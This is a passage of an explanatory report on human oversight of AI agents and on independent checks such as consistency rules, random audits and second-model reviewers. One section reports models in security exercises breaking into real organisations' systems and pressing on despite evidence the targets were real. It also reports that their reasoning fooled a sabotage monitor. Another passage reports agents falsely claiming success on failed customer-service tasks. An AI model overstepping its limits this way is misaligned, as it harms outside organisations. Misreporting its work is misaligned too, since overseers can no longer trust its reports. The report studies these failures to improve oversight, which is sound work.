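Some companies have people take over a task entirely when an agent can't complete it. Meta has tested this with half of its employees, according to a Reuters report that Shivam summarises in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. Meta's personal agent, Muse, phones US businesses to book appointments, check whether products are in stock and get quotes. In the test, Muse could pass a request to a human contractor, who then made the call.

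One employee complained that an insurance company kept hanging up when it realised the caller was an AI. Better confidence scores would not have solved this, because the company refused to talk to a machine. A Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in tests and that AI-only calls succeeded less often.

Google used human callers in a similar way for Duplex, its earlier telephone-booking system. In 2019, people started about a quarter of its calls and stepped in on 15% of the calls that the AI started. People were therefore involved in about 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15), more than twice what the 15% alone would suggest.

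Handing over a personal task can also expose private information. Meta employees worried that contractors might see sensitive details, and one employee warned that a single bug could cause this. The cost of a review in the cost rule should therefore include lost privacy as well as the reviewer's time. Meta said it was running the test partly to develop privacy protections before a public release.

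A contractor can rescue a call that visibly fails. But if Muse books the wrong day on a call that goes smoothly, there may be nothing to prompt Muse or Meta to hand it over.

### Agents that acted on a false premise

In Austin, an assistant gave the car wrong information after the car had stopped. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents at Anthropic in which the models' instructions were wrong from the beginning. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

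The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real but did not stop in time. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran parts of the session, it usually continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

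In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of its actions without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In reruns, clearer evidence did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The false instructions therefore explain only part of what happened.

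These incidents also show that a model's written reasoning can mislead whoever checks it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A person who read only that reasoning might have made the same mistake. It is unknown whether a confidence-based alarm would have gone off.

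In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this case. If that assessment is correct, even an agent that recognised it should stop would have needed a working way to do so.

### Gaps in company records

Companies decide much of what the public learns about their handovers. Waymo cited trade secrets at a regulatory hearing in January 2026 when it declined to say how many of its cars had stalled during a power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed 1,593 stops.

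That number depends on the regulator's definition, which counts stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. A two-minute stop counts the same as a 50-minute one. Waymo points out that the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help. At the city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, but we can't tell much from that about the disruption they caused.

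Records of ordinary use also often lack a fair comparison group. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and another AI model judged the harm.

The percentages also leave out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions were longer. Then there would be 63 flagged cases of serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 automated ones.

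Anthropic found the first three security incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, and the company discovered the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened. It then searched roughly 481 million records, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Because Claude was reviewing other Claude models, it could have overlooked some of the evidence they had discounted.

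## Tests of checks that do not use the system's own confidence

An independent check looks for errors without using the tested system's confidence or reasoning, much as a separate level switch protects a tank whose gauge has stuck. Such checks can find errors the system made with confidence, but they miss some errors too, and they add computing, staff time or delay.

### Consistency rules

Some errors break a rule that every correct output should satisfy. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turned such rules into short programs called model assertions. One of the rules applies to software that finds cars in street video. The software examines each frame separately, so it may find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the third. A real car doesn't vanish for a fraction of a second, so the rule flags any object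 that appears, disappears and reappears within a set time.

Kang and colleagues wrote six rules, none longer than 60 lines of code, and checked 50 random alarms from each. The model had made a mistake in 88% to 100% of them, compared with only 40% of alarms in the 1,000-decision example. In video, the rules also found errors with higher confidence scores than 94% of the software's detections. A confidence threshold high enough to catch these errors would have escalated nearly everything. A missing car has no confidence score, so for those errors the researchers used the average from the neighbouring frames.

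These figures don't include the share of all errors that the rules caught. A car that the software misses in every frame never flickers, so the flicker rule can't find it. Another rule compares the cars found by a camera with those found by lidar, a laser scanner. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but if both miss the same car, no alarm sounds. The rules also covered only mistakes that developers had already noticed.

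### Rules for agents

Similar rules now exist for language-model agents, which often get their facts by querying databases. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one request by ignoring part of it or cutting the results short, without an error message. In the worst case, the returned count was 691 times too large.

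Their main check uses a simple identity:

records matching A and B + records matching A but not B = records matching A

Suppose a catalogue has 100 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. An agent requests a count of human liver samples, but the database ignores "liver" and returns 100. The check then requests a count of human samples not from the liver. The database ignores that condition too and returns 100 again. The two counts add up to 200, but there are only 100 human samples, so at least one count must be wrong.

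Dip and colleagues planted faults like this in a simulated catalogue and tested seven open models. The program that ran the agent's queries also ran the check, and the researchers varied what happened when the check failed.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
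| The program withholds the number | 1.7% |

After a warning, the agents' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, but most agents still reported the suspect number. A good check therefore achieves little if the system being checked decides how to respond. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without the check and 0.5% of the time when the program withheld the suspect number.

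The check withholds wrong numbers but doesn't correct them. With the strictest version, the open models gave no answer in 95.8% of the faulty runs. If one request in four met a fault, the check would lower the error rate from 24.6% to 3.3%, but it would also lower the share of tasks answered from 90% to 67%. A person who received the unanswered tasks would need another source for the count, because the database would mislead them too. The check also misses faults that keep the sum correct. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

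Rules can also test an action before an agent takes it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied simulated airline customer service, where 78% of one agent's failures left the booking records wrong without any error message. The researchers added four rules that compared each proposed change with the records and the airline's policy. These raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The rule against ineligible cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked GPT-4o-mini, but another rule was right only 5% of the time. An organisation therefore has to test its rules as carefully as its model.

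A program can check some policies against data, for example by looking up whether a ticket is refundable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats these separately from policies that cannot become exact rules, such as a ban on sharing personal information, which requires a fallible judgment about what a message contains.

A program that can inspect the result should do so instead of accepting the agent's report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs. Agents wrongly reported success in 44% to 52% of failures when only they could check the records, but in 3% when a simulated customer could check as well. The two kinds of task differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

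### Searching for confident errors

Rules catch only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. To find others, people have to check decisions the system passed, and Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones. Their method groups confident decisions that have similar features and similar confidence, and a person labels one case from each group. The method then picks the next case from the group with the highest score. A group's score is how productive it has been at revealing errors so far, plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels. The bonus keeps the search from settling on the first group that contains an error.

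In one test, the only dogs the model had seen were black. The search kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the model often mistook for cats, and spent less time on white cats. With a budget to label 20% of the confident cases, the search did better than checking them at random or starting with the least confident.

The benefit depends on errors clustering. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors among the 850 passed decisions fall in a group of 50 decisions about self-employed applicants. The other 800 decisions form nine groups. Sixty random reviews would find about three errors. A simple search could review three decisions from each of the ten groups and use the remaining 30 reviews on the group where it found the most errors. The first three reviews of self-employed applicants would find at least one error about 94% of the time, and the search would then find about 20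 errors in total. If the errors were spread evenly over the groups, the search would do no better than random reviews.

Later methods search for errors in language models. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, first asked models about 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs, then about paragraphs similar to those that had caused many mistakes. On average, the eight models tested, all now old, answered 38% of the resulting questions incorrectly, compared with 30% for an earlier automated method.

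Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested assistants that answer questions about meetings. They grouped questions by the kind of thinking required, such as remembering who said what, and gave each group a priority:

priority = failure rate + √(ln N / k)

Here N is the number of questions asked so far and k is the number from the group being scored. After 100 questions, a group with 40 questions and a 20% failure rate scores 0.54. A group with five questions and no failures scores 0.96, so the search picks its next question from that group. This search found problems in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for random questions.

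An AI evaluator based on GPT-5.2 graded those answers, and one of the assistants was also a version of GPT-5.2, so the two may have shared some blind spots. Neither group of researchers limited its search to confident errors, so some of the errors they found might also have set off a confidence-based alarm.

### Random audits

A guided search targets cases where errors are likely, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the system is wrong overall. That estimate can come from a random audit, in which a person checks a random sample of the decisions that the system passed.

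Without an audit, an organisation may learn the correct answers only for escalated cases. In the 1,000-decision example, its records would contain the 60 errors the alarm caught and none of the 40 it missed. The alarm would therefore appear to catch every error. Retraining the system on these records might improve it on low-confidence cases but would do little to correct its confident mistakes.

An audit of 60 of the 850 passed decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 errors:

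1 − (810/850 × 809/849 × … × 751/791) ≈ 0.95

The audit is large enough to show that there is a problem, but too small to show how big it is. It will include 2.8 errors on average. If it finds three, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

If an audit finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 divided by the number of cases audited. This is called the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 cases puts the rate below about 1%, because if 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). To put the rate below 0.1%, an organisation would have to audit about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

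The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If auditors notice only half of them, a clean audit of 300 cases supports a limit of 2%, not 1%. A small group can also have a high error rate even when the overall rate is low. If 1% of passed decisions involve self-employed applicants, an audit of 300 will include only about three such cases. Sampling each group separately would help but would take more reviews.

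Audits measure the problem but leave most of the errors in place. The 60 reviews in the example would miss about 37 of the 40 errors. They would find about one error in every 21 reviews, compared with one in every 2.5 for the alarm. Reviews done after the decisions take effect may come too late even for the errors they find. Audits are mainly useful for showing whether the organisation needs a higher threshold or a new rule.

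Expert checks can also help decide how much work to leave to an AI. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) combines AI and expert labels to keep the overall error rate of a dataset near a chosen level. In its tests, this saved 14% to 60% of the expert labels, depending on the task. Corrections to a dataset can wait, which is often not true of a payment or a deleted file.

### Escalation by consequence

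An organisation can send costly or irreversible actions to a person however confident the system is. The cost rule leads to much the same policy when errors are very expensive. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the system should act alone only above 99.9% confidence. An organisation would need about 3,000 audited cases without an error to show that the system's answers at a given confidence level are right that often. Few organisations will have such a record for an action like deleting a customer database, so most have little reason to trust the confidence score for it.

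*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind with five Qwen models in simulated customer service. Before an agent could make certain changes, such as exchanging an order, the customer had to confirm that exact change, and each confirmation worked only once. The rules stopped 338 changes that customers had not confirmed. When agents received an explanation of each refusal, their success rate fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, not a significant difference. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar system in which the agent's own statements never count as evidence, so an agent that wrongly believes the customer has agreed can't proceed.

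In a second test, no one was available to approve changes. The rules cut the success rate of direct attempts to make agents do harm from 57.9% to 5.9%, but they also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The two tests used different tasks, but the large drop in success on harmless tasks suggests these rules are practical only if someone can answer requests for approval.

That person's attention is also limited. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 decisions are large payments. The alarm already flags seven or eight of them, so escalating all large payments adds about 42 reviews. If these payments are wrong as often as the other decisions the alarm doesn't flag, the extra reviews contain about two errors. If reviewers catch every error, the extra reviews are worthwhile when an error costs more than about 21 reviews. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's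 trial, an error has to cost more than about 156 reviews.

Requiring approval for many actions can therefore make review less effective, because reviewers who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. Sankar and colleagues could not measure this effect because they used a language model to simulate the customers. An automated check like the one in Claude Code can screen out many of the harmless requests before they reach reviewers.

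A limit on individual actions can also miss harm that builds up gradually. An agent that needs approval for any payment above $1,000 could make 20 payments of $900 without asking. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends keeping a running total and blocking any purchase that would exceed the budget.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check can't run. Reddy and colleagues let an action through if the rule crashes, which avoids needless interruptions. Sankar and colleagues block the action if necessary evidence is missing or unreadable, which is safer when the action is irreversible.

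### Second models

A second model can review every decision much more cheaply than a person could. If two models disagree about a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, so the case is worth checking. Agreement is weaker evidence because both may have made the same mistake.

Suppose a second model reviews the 850 passed decisions, 40 of which are wrong. Each decision has two possible answers, and the second model is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it will disagree with about 36 of the wrong decisions and about 81 of the correct ones, and someone will have to review all of these. But if it repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes, it will disagree with only 16 of the 40 wrong decisions. Wu and Xiao found a larger overlap than this on invented vocabularies.

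Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

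Researchers can convert this overlap into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the logical relationship between paired sentences. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates.

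| Task | Answers combined | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing the better answer | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

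Adding more models therefore has limited value. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17, but where the key is right, agreement among the models would be misleading.

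Using a reviewer model that differs more from the model it checks may help somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how closely the writing of 38 models followed the same patterns. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models shared few errors with small open ones, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, so they would raise many false alarms as reviewers.

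A person may be a more useful check on a model than another model would be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding new evidence can help more than adding another model. Dip and colleagues also tested a second model that could block the agent's answers. In the faulty runs, 70.8% of answers were still wrong when the second model did not see the results of the extra database queries, compared with 6.1% when it did.
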